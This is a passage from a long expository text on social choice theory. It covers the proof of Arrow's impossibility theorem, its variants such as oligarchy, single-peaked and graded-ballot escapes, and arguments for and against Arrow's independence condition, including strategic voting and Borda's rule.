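The conclusion about removal still holds for voting procedures as defined earlier, but the proof needs another step. Suppose a voting procedure passes the removal test for every profile and every slate. For a fixed profile, place x above y if the procedure elects x from the slate {x, y}.

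These comparisons cannot form a cycle. Suppose the procedure elected x over y, y over z, and z over x. When all three run, it must elect one of them. If it elects x, then x must still win after y leaves, but z beats x. Electing y fails in the same way when z leaves, because x beats y, and electing z fails when x leaves, because y beats z. So the two-way results fit into a single ranking. The winner from any larger slate must also beat each rival on it, because removing all the other losers does not change the winner. The procedure therefore always elects the highest available candidate in that ranking.

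A voting procedure uses only voters' preferences among the candidates who are running. Its choice between x and y therefore depends only on how voters rank those two, so its ranking satisfies Arrow's independence. If the procedure also satisfies unanimity, the ranking satisfies the Pareto condition, and by Arrow's theorem the procedure has a dictator. Every voting procedure for three or more candidates that accepts all profiles, satisfies unanimity and has no dictator must therefore fail the removal test in at least one case.

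Pierczyński and Szufa's conclusion is therefore correct in their own framework, where a rule takes a set of candidates and voters' rankings of just those candidates. Because the input includes nothing about absent candidates, the rule can only recount the remaining rankings when a candidate is removed. In this argument, the removal test produces the ranking, and the ballot test makes that ranking independent in Arrow's sense. Dasgupta and Maskin combine the same two tests in their version of Arrow's theorem. What they call independence of irrelevant alternatives is the removal test. Their *ordinality* axiom includes the ballot test, because it requires the winner to depend only on voters' rankings of the candidates on the ballot.

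Plurality, instant runoff and the recounted Borda count all decide between two candidates by majority, so the cycle in Profile 3 is enough to show, without Arrow's theorem, that each of them fails. The theorem extends the result to procedures that decide between two candidates in other ways, such as by giving some people more votes or requiring two thirds to defeat a particular candidate.

Even for procedures that recount, the claim that every ranked rule has spoilers is too strong. The argument proves that a failure exists in some profile, but not how often such profiles occur or which slate the failure involves. If removing several losers changes the winner, then removing them one at a time must change the winner at some step, so there is always a failure caused by a single loser's departure. But that step may come after other candidates have already left, and while everyone is still running,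 there may be no single loser whose departure would change the winner.

Ranking once avoids all these failures. A loser's departure doesn't change the result, but the loser's position on the original ballots can still determine who wins. In Profile 2, the rule elects a over b even if c has died, because of where 45 of the 100 voters placed c, although the other 55 prefer b.

Dasgupta and Maskin list three methods that pass the removal test without keeping a list that includes absent candidates. Majority rule elects the Condorcet winner, who still beats every remaining rival when a loser leaves, but it elects no one in a cycle. Approval voting elects the candidate whom the most voters approve of, and range voting elects the one with the highest total grade. Under both, removing c leaves everyone else's total unchanged as long as voters do not reconsider. A voter who approved of b only to keep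 c out may withdraw that approval once c has gone. Neither method is a counterexample to the argument above, because a ranking alone does not determine a voter's approvals or grades.

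## Arrow's theorem and the work independence does in it

Arrow's theorem concerns a finite group of voters and a fixed list of at least three alternatives. It states that no method of combining the voters' rankings meets all five of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method accepts every profile, whatever mixture of rankings the voters hold.
- *Collective ordering*: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
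- *Pareto condition*: if every voter prefers x to y, the result places x above y.
- *Arrow's independence*: the collective order of x and y depends only on how voters rank x against y.
- *No dictator*: no voter's strict preferences always prevail.

Collective ordering is already part of the definition of a social welfare function, but it helps to list it separately because one response to the theorem is to weaken it. Arrow imposed unrestricted domain because a group usually has to choose a method before it knows what its members will want.

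Any four of Arrow's five conditions can be satisfied together. Pairwise majority voting fails only collective ordering, and ranking by Borda score fails only Arrow's independence. A fixed ranking that ignores the ballots fails only the Pareto condition, and copying one voter's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. Majority voting on a suitably limited set of profiles fails only unrestricted domain. With two alternatives, majority voting meets all five conditions.

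### Decisive groups

The proof below follows the pattern of Arrow's 1963 version and Amartya Sen's 1970 version, as presented in the textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* and in Starr and Moon's 2010 lecture notes, *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem*. It assumes every condition except the ban on dictators and shows that a dictator must then exist.

A group of voters is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking places x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever the other voters prefer. It is *almost decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking places x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the first notion to Arrow and the second to Sen. A decisive group is also almost decisive. The converse is not obvious, because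 a perverse rule might rank x above y when all the other voters oppose the group but not when some of them agree with it.

A dictator is a voter who is decisive for every alternative over every other. The proof first shows that a group decisive over one pair is decisive over all pairs, then that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

### Power over one pair spreads to every pair

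Suppose a group G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. Consider all profiles in which the members of G rank x>y>z and the other voters rank y above both x and z, ordering x and z however they like.

In each of these profiles, the collective ranking places x above y because G is almost decisive, and y above z because everyone prefers y to z. Rankings are transitive, so it also places x above z.

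So far the conclusion covers only profiles in which y has a particular place on the ballots. Arrow's independence extends it to every profile in which the members of G prefer x to z. For each of these, there is a profile already covered in which every voter ranks x and z the same way, because the profiles already covered include every way outsiders can order those two. By independence, the collective ranking must order x and z the same way in both profiles. G is therefore decisive for x over z.

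This step can fail for a rule that violates independence. Suppose three voters use a rule that lets voter 1 settle the order of x and y. The rule considers every strict ranking that agrees with voter 1 about x and y and with every unanimous preference. It picks the one that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences, with a fixed tie-break. Voter 1's own ranking always qualifies, so there is always at least one to choose from.

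Let voter 1 rank x>y>z. If voters 2 and 3 rank y>z>x, the rule must put x above y, because voter 1 does, and y above z, because everyone does. So x finishes above z, although two of the three voters prefer z. If voters 2 and 3 instead rank z>x>y, the rule returns z>x>y, which puts z above x even though no voter has changed their order of x and z. Voter 1 is decisive for x over y, but this gives voter 1 power over x and z only when y is suitably placed in the voters' rankings. The rule accepts every profile, always returns a ranking, satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator.

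A mirror-image argument replaces x instead of y. Suppose the members of G rank z>x>y and everyone else ranks both z and y above x. Society ranks z above x by the Pareto condition and x above y by the power of G, so it ranks z above y. By independence, G is then decisive for z over y.

These two moves are enough to make the group G decisive over every pair. Starting from x over y, G becomes decisive for x over z, then y over z, then y over x. If u and v are two further alternatives, G becomes decisive for x over v and then u over v. Moving back from x over z to x over y makes G fully decisive for x over y, where it was only almost decisive at the start. Each move uses independence again and needs a third alternative.

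### A decisive group contains a smaller one

The Pareto condition makes the whole electorate decisive for every pair. Any decisive group G with at least two members can be split into two nonempty parts, G1 and G2. Suppose the ballots are those of Profile 3, with groups in place of single voters.

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | x>y>z |
| G2 | y>z>x |
| Everyone else | z>x>y |

All of G prefers y to z, so the collective ranking places y above z. What it does with x and z is open, but there are only two possibilities:

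- It places x above z. Only G1 prefers x to z, so G1 has prevailed against everyone else.
- It places z at least as high as x. Since y is above z, y must also be above x. Only G2 prefers y to x, so G2 has prevailed against everyone else.

One part of G has prevailed on one pair in one profile. By independence, the collective ranking must order that pair the same way in every profile with the same division of opinion on it, so this part of G is almost decisive for the pair. By the spreading argument, it is then decisive for every pair.

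If that part has more than one member, it can be split again. The number of voters is finite, so repeated splitting ends with a decisive group of one voter, who is a dictator.

The Borda count shows that the second step depends on independence. With 100 voters and three candidates, any 70 voters are decisive for every pair. If all 70 prefer x to y, their ballots give x a lead of at least 70 points over y, and the other 30 ballots can reduce that lead by at most 60. If the 70 are split into two groups of 35 and everyone votes as in the table, the scores are 100 for x, 105 for y and 95 for z. Candidate x then finishes above z although only the 35 voters in G1 prefer x to z.

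Those 35 voters can't always get their way on x and z. If G1 instead ranks x>z>y and the last 30 voters rank z>y>x, everyone orders x and z as before, but z now has 130 points and x has 70. G1 had prevailed only because of where y stood on the ballots.

The argument fails at a different step for pairwise majority voting. The rule satisfies independence, and any 51 of 100 voters are decisive. But in the table it places y above z, z above x and x above y, so y above x does not follow from the first two comparisons.

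*Arrow's impossibility result* also gives a proof, based on work by John Geanakoplos, that finds the dictator directly. It starts with every voter ranking a first and b last, so that a is at the top of the collective ranking. It then moves b from last place to first on one ballot at a time. Since only b moves, independence implies that a keeps its order against every other alternative, so a stays on top until b overtakes it. The rest of the proof shows that the voter whose ballot lets b overtake a is a dictator. Under Arrow's conditions, this is the same voter whatever order the ballots are changed in, whereas under majority voting it would be whoever came at the halfway point.

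### The theorem for choices from slates

Ehlers and Weymark state the theorem for rules that choose directly from slates, without assuming a collective ranking. For each profile, such a rule picks a nonempty set of winners C(S) from every slate S. If the rule is defined for every profile and every slate drawn from a list of three or more alternatives, it must violate at least one of four conditions: Arrow's choice axiom, independence of infeasible alternatives, the Pareto condition for slates, or the ban on dictators. With ties allowed, a dictator is a voter whose favourites on S always include all of C(S).

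The result follows from the ranking version. For each profile, we rank x at least as high as y if the rule includes x in its choice from the slate {x, y}. The earlier argument for single winners extends to ties.

Arrow's choice axiom implies that the choices from pairs form a ranking. Suppose x is at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, meaning that the choice from {x, y} includes x and the choice from {y, z} includes y. Transitivity requires the choice from {x, z} to include x, and by the axiom it does if the choice from {x, y, z} includes x. Suppose instead that the choice from {x, y, z} leaves x out. If it includes y, the choice from {x, y} must be y alone, which contradicts the first assumption. If it is z alone, the choice from {y, z} must also be z alone, which contradicts the second. The choice from {x, y, z} therefore includes x, and so does the choice from {x, z}.

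The choice C(S) from a larger slate S consists of the highest members of S in this ranking. If x is in C(S), then by the choice axiom x is also chosen from {x, y} for every y in S. Conversely, if x at least ties with every member of S, then x is chosen from {x, w} for any w in C(S). By the choice axiom, the choice from {x, w} is the part of C(S) that lies in {x, w}, so x is in C(S).

The rest of the argument is the same as for single winners. The ranking satisfies Arrow's independence and the Pareto condition, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator. A candidate therefore cannot be among the highest-ranked on a slate if the dictator strictly prefers another candidate on that slate.

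The proof of Arrow's theorem relies on slates of two candidates, which matter little to candidate stability because it concerns one candidate leaving a large field. Grether and Plott showed that Arrow's four conditions still conflict when the rule covers only large slates, and the candidate stability theorem uses this result.

### Giving up the Pareto condition

A rule that returns the same ranking whatever the voters prefer satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except Pareto. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that dropping Pareto makes very few better rules possible.

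Suppose first that the rule settles no comparison in advance, so that for any x and y, x finishes above y in some profile. If such a rule satisfies Arrow's independence, it has either a dictator or an *inverse dictator*, a voter whose every strict preference the collective ranking reverses. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* gives this result, which goes back to Yasusuke Murakami as well as Wilson. If ballots and results contain no ties, there are exactly two such rules for each voter, according to *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009). If ties are possible, other voters' preferences can still matter where the dictator is indifferent.

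*A Generalization of Campbell and Kelly's Trade-off Theorem* (Cato and Sekiguchi, 2010) sets out Wilson's more general result, which allows the rule to fix some comparisons in advance. The rule divides the alternatives into blocks and ranks the blocks in an order that no ballot can change. Within each block, one voter is a dictator or inverse dictator, all the alternatives always tie, or there are only two alternatives.

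Majority voting can order a block of two alternatives. A committee could always rank a and b above c and d, and use majority votes to order a against b and c against d. This rule always returns a ranking, satisfies Arrow's independence and has no dictator. But it places a above c even when every member prefers c.

Dividing power more equally in such a system means fixing more comparisons in advance. Cato and Sekiguchi give an example with six alternatives, which form 15 pairs. If three people each dictate over one block, and the blocks contain three, two and one alternatives, the rule fixes 11 of the pairs regardless of anyone's preferences. If each block contains two alternatives, power is more equal, but the rule fixes 12. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly had found in 1993 that, in general, the rule fixes at least half of the pairs in advance unless some individual decides at least half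 of them.

### Letting ties be intransitive

Arrow defended collective ordering partly on the ground that a group's choice should not depend on the route taken to reach it. Majority voting in Profile 3 does not meet this requirement. Suppose the group votes on two pairs and then chooses between the winners. If the pairs are {a, b} and {b, c}, the winners are a and b, and the group then chooses a. If the pairs are {a, c} and {b, c}, the winners are c and b, and the group then chooses b.

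Charles Plott pointed out in 1973 that avoiding this problem requires less than a full ranking. It is enough that every comparison has a result and that strict collective preference is transitive, a condition called *quasi-transitivity*. Ties need not be transitive, so x may tie with y and y with z even though x beats z.

But weakening collective ordering in this way only replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, as Allan Gibbard had already proved in 1969. In Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, the name for the result is a "liberum veto oligarchy". If the rule keeps Arrow's other conditions apart from the ban on dictators, there is a group of voters, the oligarchs, with two powers:

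- If all the oligarchs prefer x to y, then x finishes above y.
- If even one oligarch prefers x to y, then y does not finish above x.

An oligarchy can consist of a single dictator or include every voter, as it does under the *Pareto extension rule*. This rule ranks x above y if all voters prefer x to y, and two alternatives tie if neither is unanimously preferred. In Profile 2, where 45 voters rank a>c>b and 55 rank b>a>c, a beats c but both tie with b. In Profile 3 every pair ties. The rule treats voters equally, but it leaves their disagreements unresolved.

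Gibbard's theorem can be proved with the same tools as Arrow's. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, notes that the spreading argument needs only quasi-transitivity, while the splitting argument needs full transitivity because it combines a strict preference with a possible tie. The spreading argument therefore still works for Gibbard's theorem.

Suppose that G and H are both decisive, and that voters in both groups rank x>y>z, those only in G rank z>x>y, those only in H rank y>z>x, and everyone else ranks z>y>x. Then the social ranking puts x above y because of G and y above z because of H, so it puts x above z. Only the voters in both groups prefer x to z, so by independence and spreading, the overlap of G and H is itself decisive. The overlap cannot be empty, because everyone would then prefer z to x and the Pareto condition would put z above x. There is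 therefore one smallest decisive group, contained in all the others, and its members are the oligarchs.

To see that each oligarch has a veto, suppose that y is above x in some profile although an oligarch, Ann, prefers x to y. Keep everyone's order of x and y, let Ann rank x>z>y, and let everyone else put z last. By independence y is still above x, and by the Pareto condition x is above z, so y is above z. Everyone except Ann prefers y to z, and Ann prefers z to y, so by independence and spreading the electorate without Ann is decisive. This is impossible, because Ann belongs to every decisive group.

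Restoring full transitivity reduces the oligarchy to one person. If there were more, let one of them, Ann, rank x>y>z and let the other oligarchs rank y>z>x. Then society ranks y above z, since all the oligarchs do, and x ties with both y and z, since the oligarchs disagree about those pairs. But if y is above z and z ties with x, full transitivity requires y to be above x, which contradicts their tie.

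Some rules give up even quasi-transitivity and guarantee only that strict collective preferences never form a cycle. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* describes one that places x above y only if x wins more than a certain share of the voters who are not indifferent. The share is two thirds with three alternatives, so every comparison in Profile 3 is a tie, and nine tenths with ten. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that when there are at least as many alternatives as voters, some individual has a veto under any rule that avoids such cycles, satisfies independence, treats alternatives alike and never lowers an alternative because it gained support.

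### Single-peaked preferences

Independence can be kept without these drawbacks if some profiles never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa bear ranks hot>warm>cold, Mama bear ranks cold>warm>hot, and Baby bear ranks warm>hot>cold. These preferences are *single-peaked*: when the temperatures are placed on a line from cold to hot, each bear likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. This is Duncan Black's condition for avoiding majority cycles. Warm porridge beats both hot and cold by 2 votes to 1.

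Black proved that majority voting produces a ranking from such preferences if the number of voters is odd. The proof is short if no voter has ties. Let left, middle and right be any three alternatives, named by their order on the line. Nobody ranks middle last, so a voter who prefers left to middle also prefers middle to right, and therefore left to right. If a majority prefers left to middle, the same majority therefore prefers left to right. This rules out a cycle in which left beats middle, middle beats right and right beats left. Swapping left and right in the argument rules out the opposite cycle. An odd number of voters also rules out tied votes, so the results form a ranking.

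The winner is the favourite of the *median voter*, the voter whose favourite has as many other voters' favourites on its left as on its right. If a rival lies to the left of the winner, the median voter and everyone whose favourite is further right form a majority against that rival. The same holds for a rival on the right.

Majority voting on single-peaked profiles satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, as long as the range of possible preferences is wide enough that no voter is always on the winning side. The second step in the proof of Arrow's theorem fails here. Any majority is still decisive, but the ballots of Profile 3 cannot be used to split it, because they are not single-peaked.

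If the number of voters is even, ties can make the majority relation intransitive. Suppose one voter ranks c>a>b and another ranks b>c>a, which are single-peaked with c in the middle. Then a ties with b and b ties with c, but c beats a by 2 to 0. Hervé Moulin's *phantom voter* avoids this. The group adds one ballot, fixed in advance and single-peaked along the same line, and takes a majority vote of the enlarged electorate. If the phantom ballot is b>c>a, the result is b>c>a. The rule still satisfies Arrow's independence because the extra ballot is the same in every profile.

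This solution depends on voters seeing the options in much the same terms. Discussion may help them do so, and List and colleagues found some evidence for this in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue before giving their views. But *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* points out that a constitution can hardly provide for throwing out the votes whenever the ballots fail a mathematical condition. A public election needs a rule that works for every profile.

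### Graded ballots

The other way to keep independence is to collect more than rankings. Voters can give each candidate a grade from an ordered list, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. The restated conditions require the rule to accept every combination of grades and to order any two candidates using only the grades that voters give to those two.

Ranking candidates by their *median grade* satisfies the restated conditions when the number of voters is odd and at least three. The median is the middle grade when all of a candidate's grades are listed in order. In the table below, the three voters have the same rankings as in Profile 3.

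| Voter | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | excellent | good | poor |
| 2 | terrible | excellent | acceptable |
| 3 | acceptable | poor | good |
| Median | acceptable | good | acceptable |

Candidate b wins, and a and c tie. The ranking cannot contain a cycle, because the grades are ordered. Independence holds because a candidate's median depends on no other candidate's grades. For the Pareto condition, suppose every voter grades x above y. More than half of the voters give y at least its median grade, and each of them gives x a higher grade than that, so x has the higher median. No voter is a dictator, because if one voter grades x good and y poor, and all the others do the reverse, y finishes above x.

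Even in this example the method has a drawback, because b wins although voters 1 and 3 both grade a above b. The economists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed median grading into *majority judgment*, which also uses the other grades to break ties between candidates with the same median.

Balinski and Laraki require voters to share a "common language" of grades. The philosopher Michael Morreau objected in 2016 that people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. If voter 1 in the table called b acceptable rather than good, all three candidates would tie, yet voter 1 might think just as well of b and only have a stricter standard for "good".

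If voters' thresholds could be anything, a set of grades would carry no more information than the rankings behind it. A rule that ignored differences due only to thresholds would then have to give the same result for any two sets of grades with the same rankings. It would in effect be a rule for rankings, and if the scale had enough grades, the restated independence condition would become Arrow's own. Morreau shows that an impossibility result close to Arrow's then holds.

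Sen had similarly found in 1970 that numerical measures of how much each person gains from an outcome are not enough to avoid the impossibility unless they can be compared between people. Median grading likewise works only to the extent that one voter's "good" means about the same as another's. Morreau does not show that real voters differ this much, and a scale with a well-understood use, such as school marks, may keep their thresholds fairly close.

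A voter's thresholds may also change when the set of candidates does. If all grades stay the same, a loser's withdrawal cannot change the winner under median grading, because the other candidates' medians don't change. But voter 3 in the table, who ranks c>a>b, might grade a as acceptable while c is running and as excellent once c withdraws and a is the best candidate left. This regrading would raise a's median from acceptable to excellent, and a would beat b. The losing candidate's withdrawal would then change the winner, although no voter had changed their order of a and b.

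The restated independence condition permits this because one of a's grades has changed. It constrains how the rule uses grades but not how voters choose them. Suppose every voter graded only by comparison, calling the best candidate on the slate excellent and the worst terrible, and grading the others by their order alone. The winner would then depend only on how voters ranked the candidates who were running. With some way to break ties, median grading would be a voting procedure in the earlier sense, and it would fail the removal test in some profile, as every such procedure does if it satisfies unanimity and has no dictator. With two candidates, it would be majority voting.

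## Arguments for and against Arrow's independence

Arrow's theorem means that every group must give up at least one of the five conditions. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies independence. Whether this failure is a defect depends on the case for independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the literature justifying it as surprisingly small.

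### Observability

In the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow argued that collective decisions should rest on observable preferences. We can find out whether a person prefers x to y by offering both and seeing which one they take. We cannot run this test on options that society cannot provide, so Arrow concluded that society's choice should not depend on what people think of them.

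Bengt Hansson objected in 1973 that this argument concerns one given slate of available options, whereas Condition 3 covers every slate. If a, b and c are all running, voters' opinions of c are as observable as their opinions of a and b. Yet Condition 3, applied to the slate of a and b, prevents the collective ranking of those two from depending on opinions of c.

Arrow argued that only preferences among the available alternatives are observable. Applying this argument to each slate in turn supports only independence of infeasible alternatives, which the recounted Borda count satisfies, as Kretz and Puppe (2025) note in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*. The impossibility theorem also requires the assumption that society uses one ranking to choose from every slate, and the observability argument gives no reason to assume that.

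### Relevance

The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 2003 that the word "irrelevant" has two senses. In everyday speech, an irrelevant option is one that nobody can choose. Mackie argued that Arrow's condition gets its appeal from this sense, but that it also excludes opinions about options people can choose.

Mackie's example is the US presidential election of 2000, in which George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader ran. Whether the electorate preferred Gore to Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln or George Washington, who were not candidates. Arrow's condition also requires that this preference not depend on what voters thought of Nader, who was a candidate.

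A defender can reply that Nader's presence on the ballot makes opinions of him relevant to whether he should win, but not necessarily to whether Gore should rank above Bush. Mackie's argument therefore removes a bad reason for the condition but doesn't prove the condition wrong. To prove it wrong, we need a case in which opinions of a third candidate ought to affect how two others compare.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit 2020) uses majority cycles as a case against Arrow's independence. Suppose three voters rank a>b>c, b>a>c and c>a>b. Candidate a beats both rivals by 2 to 1, and b beats c by 2 to 1, so it seems clear that a should rank above b. Now let the second voter swap a and c, which creates a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. No voter has changed their order of a and b, so Arrow's independence requires a to stay above b. But any rule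 that treats voters alike and candidates alike must now declare a three-way tie.

Holliday and Pacuit conclude that the same lead over a rival can be enough to defeat them in one election but not in another. They compare this to calling someone tall, which depends on who else is present. A defender of independence could instead accept the majority cycle in Profile 3 and stop requiring a ranking. Holliday and Pacuit reject this because every candidate would then be defeated, and an election has to leave somebody who can win.

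They therefore weaken the condition. If a defeats b, the defeat must survive any change that keeps every voter's order of a and b and otherwise only removes other candidates or reduces the margins in other contests. Such changes can't create a cycle or strengthen one. They prove that a rule called Split Cycle recognizes the most defeats of any rule satisfying this condition and five more familiar ones. Split Cycle discards the win or wins with the smallest margin in each majority cycle and counts the remaining wins as defeats. In Profile 3 every margin is 1, so no defeats remain.

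*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* generalizes the idea. How far a is ahead of b depends only on how voters rank those two, but the lead a needs to rank above b can depend on the whole profile. One rule of this kind places a above b only if a beats b and every candidate who beats a also beats b. In Profile 3, c beats a but not b, so a and b tie. Under Arrow's full independence, a quasi-transitive rule would lead to an oligarchy, but this rule is quasi-transitive and gives nobody a veto.

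*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* treats the results of a and b against other candidates as relevant to the choice between a and b, and only the contests between those other candidates as irrelevant, whereas Arrow's independence treats both as irrelevant. If a is the only winner, a change in the margin between c and d alone must not make b the only winner. The Borda count satisfies this condition because a candidate's score depends only on that candidate's own head-to-head votes. In Mackie's example, the condition makes no contest irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore, since every contest among Bush, Gore and Nader involves Bush or Gore.

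### One voter, one swap

The economist Ian Little made a broader objection in 1952. He wrote that if people's tastes change, we should expect a new collective ordering, but there is no reason it should differ from the old one in any particular way. His argument would rule out Arrow's independence and any other condition that compares the results of different profiles.

One reply is that a group usually adopts a rule before it knows what its members will want, so it must also judge how the rule would respond to other preferences. In 2014 the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn proved that Arrow's condition is equivalent to a requirement on such responses, *unilateral flip independence*. If one voter swaps two candidates who are next to each other on the ballot and nothing else changes, the collective ranking may change only in how it orders those two.

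The proof is short when ballots have no ties. Arrow's independence implies the flip condition because swapping two neighbours on a ballot leaves that voter's order of every other pair unchanged. For the converse, take two profiles such that each voter orders x and y the same way in both. We can turn each ballot in the first profile into the same voter's ballot in the second by repeatedly swapping neighbours that the second ballot ranks in the opposite order. We never swap x and y with each other, because both ballots rank them in the same order, so by the flip condition no step changes their collective order.

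According to Holliday and Pacuit, Patty and Penn see this equivalence as a basic reason for the appeal of Arrow's condition. In Profile 1, plurality ranks a above b by 40 first places to 35, and another 25 voters rank c>b>a. If those voters swap c and b one at a time, the fifth swap makes a and b tie, and the sixth puts b ahead. The sixth voter has changed only their ranking of b and c, but the group's ranking of a and b has changed. A critic may find this harmless because the voter has given b more support, while a defender would object that the voter ranks b above a just as before.

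The equivalence also means that any counterexample to Arrow's condition is a counterexample to the flip condition. Holliday and Pacuit's counterexample is a single swap, so they object that the flip condition, like Arrow's, takes no account of the wider profile.

Holliday and Pacuit report that Patty and Penn (2019), in *A defense of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives*, find the condition compelling for decisions based on several criteria but not for elections. In multi-criteria decisions, the criteria take the place of voters. For instance, an engineer might rank designs separately by cost, weight and strength, and then need one overall ranking.

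The philosopher Susan Hurley pointed out a problem with this use, which is that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way. If that holds for all the criteria in a decision, the options have just one possible profile, and a condition that compares profiles has no effect. The defence then depends on cases in which the rankings could have been different, as when an engineer chooses a method before measuring the designs.

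### Strategic voting

Blin considers preventing dishonest voting the strongest reason for independence. The argument relies on a theorem that Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) published separately. Satterthwaite had already connected dishonest voting with independence in *Strategy Proofness and Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (1974).

The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* applies to a rule that takes a ranking without ties from each of finitely many voters and always names one winner. There must be at least three candidates, each of whom wins in some profile. A voter can *manipulate* the rule if, in some profile, a false ranking would elect a candidate they truly prefer to the one their true ranking would elect. The theorem states that if no voter can manipulate the rule, one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

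We can derive this from Arrow's theorem. Suppose nobody can manipulate the rule, and one voter's change of ballot changes the winner from x to w. The old ballot must rank x above w, since otherwise a voter who sincerely held that ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. By the same reasoning, the new ballot must rank w above x. So the winner can change from x to w only if the voter moves w from below x to above x.

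We can compare two candidates, x and y, by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two, and seeing who wins. The winner must be x or y. Suppose we start from a profile in which x wins and replace its ballots one at a time with the new ones. A third candidate could take over from x or y only if the new ballot ranked that candidate above the previous winner, but every new ballot ranks x and y above everyone else.

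The result also depends only on how voters order x and y. Suppose two profiles have x and y at the top of every ballot, and each voter ranks the two in the same order in both profiles. If we change one profile into the other one ballot at a time, no voter reverses x and y, so the winner cannot change. These comparisons therefore satisfy Arrow's independence. They also satisfy the Pareto condition, because changing ballots one at a time also shows that a candidate at the top of every ballot must win.

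The comparisons also form a ranking. Suppose x wins when every voter moves x, y and z to the top of the ballot. If every voter then moves y to third place, no candidate rises above x on any ballot, so x still wins. Then x ranks above z and, by the same reasoning, above y. Any three candidates therefore include one who ranks above the other two, so the comparisons cannot form a cycle. By Arrow's theorem, some voter dictates the ranking.

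The dictator's favourite, say x, must always win the election itself. If z won instead, lifting x and z to the top of every ballot would raise no candidate above z, so z would still win. But then z would rank above x, although the dictator prefers x.

The political scientist Iain McLean argued in 2003 that voting rules should therefore satisfy independence, and that without it "you have gross manipulability". The derivation supports part of this claim, since it shows that if a rule's two-way comparisons, made in the way just described, violate independence, somebody can manipulate the rule in some profile.

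Voters can manipulate an election even when its pairwise comparisons satisfy Arrow's independence. Suppose a group elects the Condorcet winner, breaking cycles in alphabetical order, and three voters rank c>a>b, a>c>b and b>c>a. Candidate c beats both rivals by 2 to 1 and wins. If the second voter falsely submits a>b>c, the majorities form a cycle and a, that voter's favourite, wins. Pairwise majority voting satisfies Arrow's independence in both cases. The manipulation works because the group must choose a winner even when the comparisons form no ranking.

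The theorem does not justify the word "gross", since it shows that at least one profile allows manipulation but not how many do, or how much a voter must know to exploit them. Arrow's condition also applies to the order of the losing candidates, and voters who care only about who wins have no reason to lie to change that order.

The strategic argument for independence is strongest when preferences are restricted. On single-peaked profiles with an odd number of voters, majority voting satisfies independence and elects the median voter's favourite. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the winner can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the winner's right, which moves the winner further from the voter's true favourite. Hervé Moulin used phantom voters to describe a class of such rules that nobody can manipulate.

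### Information that pairwise comparison leaves out

Critics of independence argue that ignoring the other candidates discards evidence that a fair rule should use. Saari's *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* traces Arrow's result to one such loss. Suppose a voter chooses between a and b, between b and c, and between a and c. Of the eight possible sets of answers, six correspond to rankings and two are cycles. A rule that satisfies independence treats each pair separately, so it makes no use of the fact that a voter's three answers form a ranking.

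Such a rule could be applied unchanged to voters with cyclic preferences. If every voter preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, the Pareto condition would require the group to have the same cycle. Two voters with that cycle and a third with its reverse would produce the same majority tallies as Profile 3. Saari argues that we should not expect consistent results from a method that uses no information that distinguishes consistent voters from inconsistent ones.

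A defender of independence can answer that the separation is deliberate. Condorcet wanted each comparison on a ballot to count only towards the pair it was about. The loss does no harm when the pairwise tallies form a ranking, as they do with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters. Saari's argument explains why independence causes trouble when the tallies don't form a ranking, but we still need a reason to think that a candidate's place on the whole ballot tells us something about its merits.

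### Strength of preference

In Profile 2, the Borda count ranks a above b, but it ranks b above a once 45 voters move c from between the two to the bottom. Arrow's independence forbids this reversal. Maskin (2024) defends it in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, arguing that a voter who places c between a and b is likely to see a bigger difference between them than one who places c below both.

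The argument imagines an outside observer who knows a voter's ranking but not how strongly the voter feels. Let u(a), u(b) and u(c) measure how much the voter values each alternative. The observer treats them as draws from an unknown probability distribution and assumes only that the distribution is *exchangeable*, which means that swapping the names of the alternatives leaves all the probabilities the same. The expected gap between a and b is then larger if c lies between them:

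> E[ |u(a) − u(b)| given that c is between a and b ] > E[ |u(a) − u(b)| given that c is not between them ]

To see why, suppose the three values are 10, 6 and 0. By exchangeability, each way of assigning them to the alternatives is equally likely. The gap between a and b is 10 if c is in the middle, 4 if c is at the bottom and 6 if c is at the top. Whatever the three values are, the gap is largest when c is in the middle, because it then covers the whole range. Averaging over all possible values gives the inequality.

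Maskin points out that the observer can infer nothing else from the ranking. For example, the observer cannot tell whether the gap between the other two alternatives is larger with c at the top or at the bottom. If the values from top to bottom are 10, 6 and 0, the gap is larger with c at the top, but if they are 10, 4 and 0, it is larger with c at the bottom.

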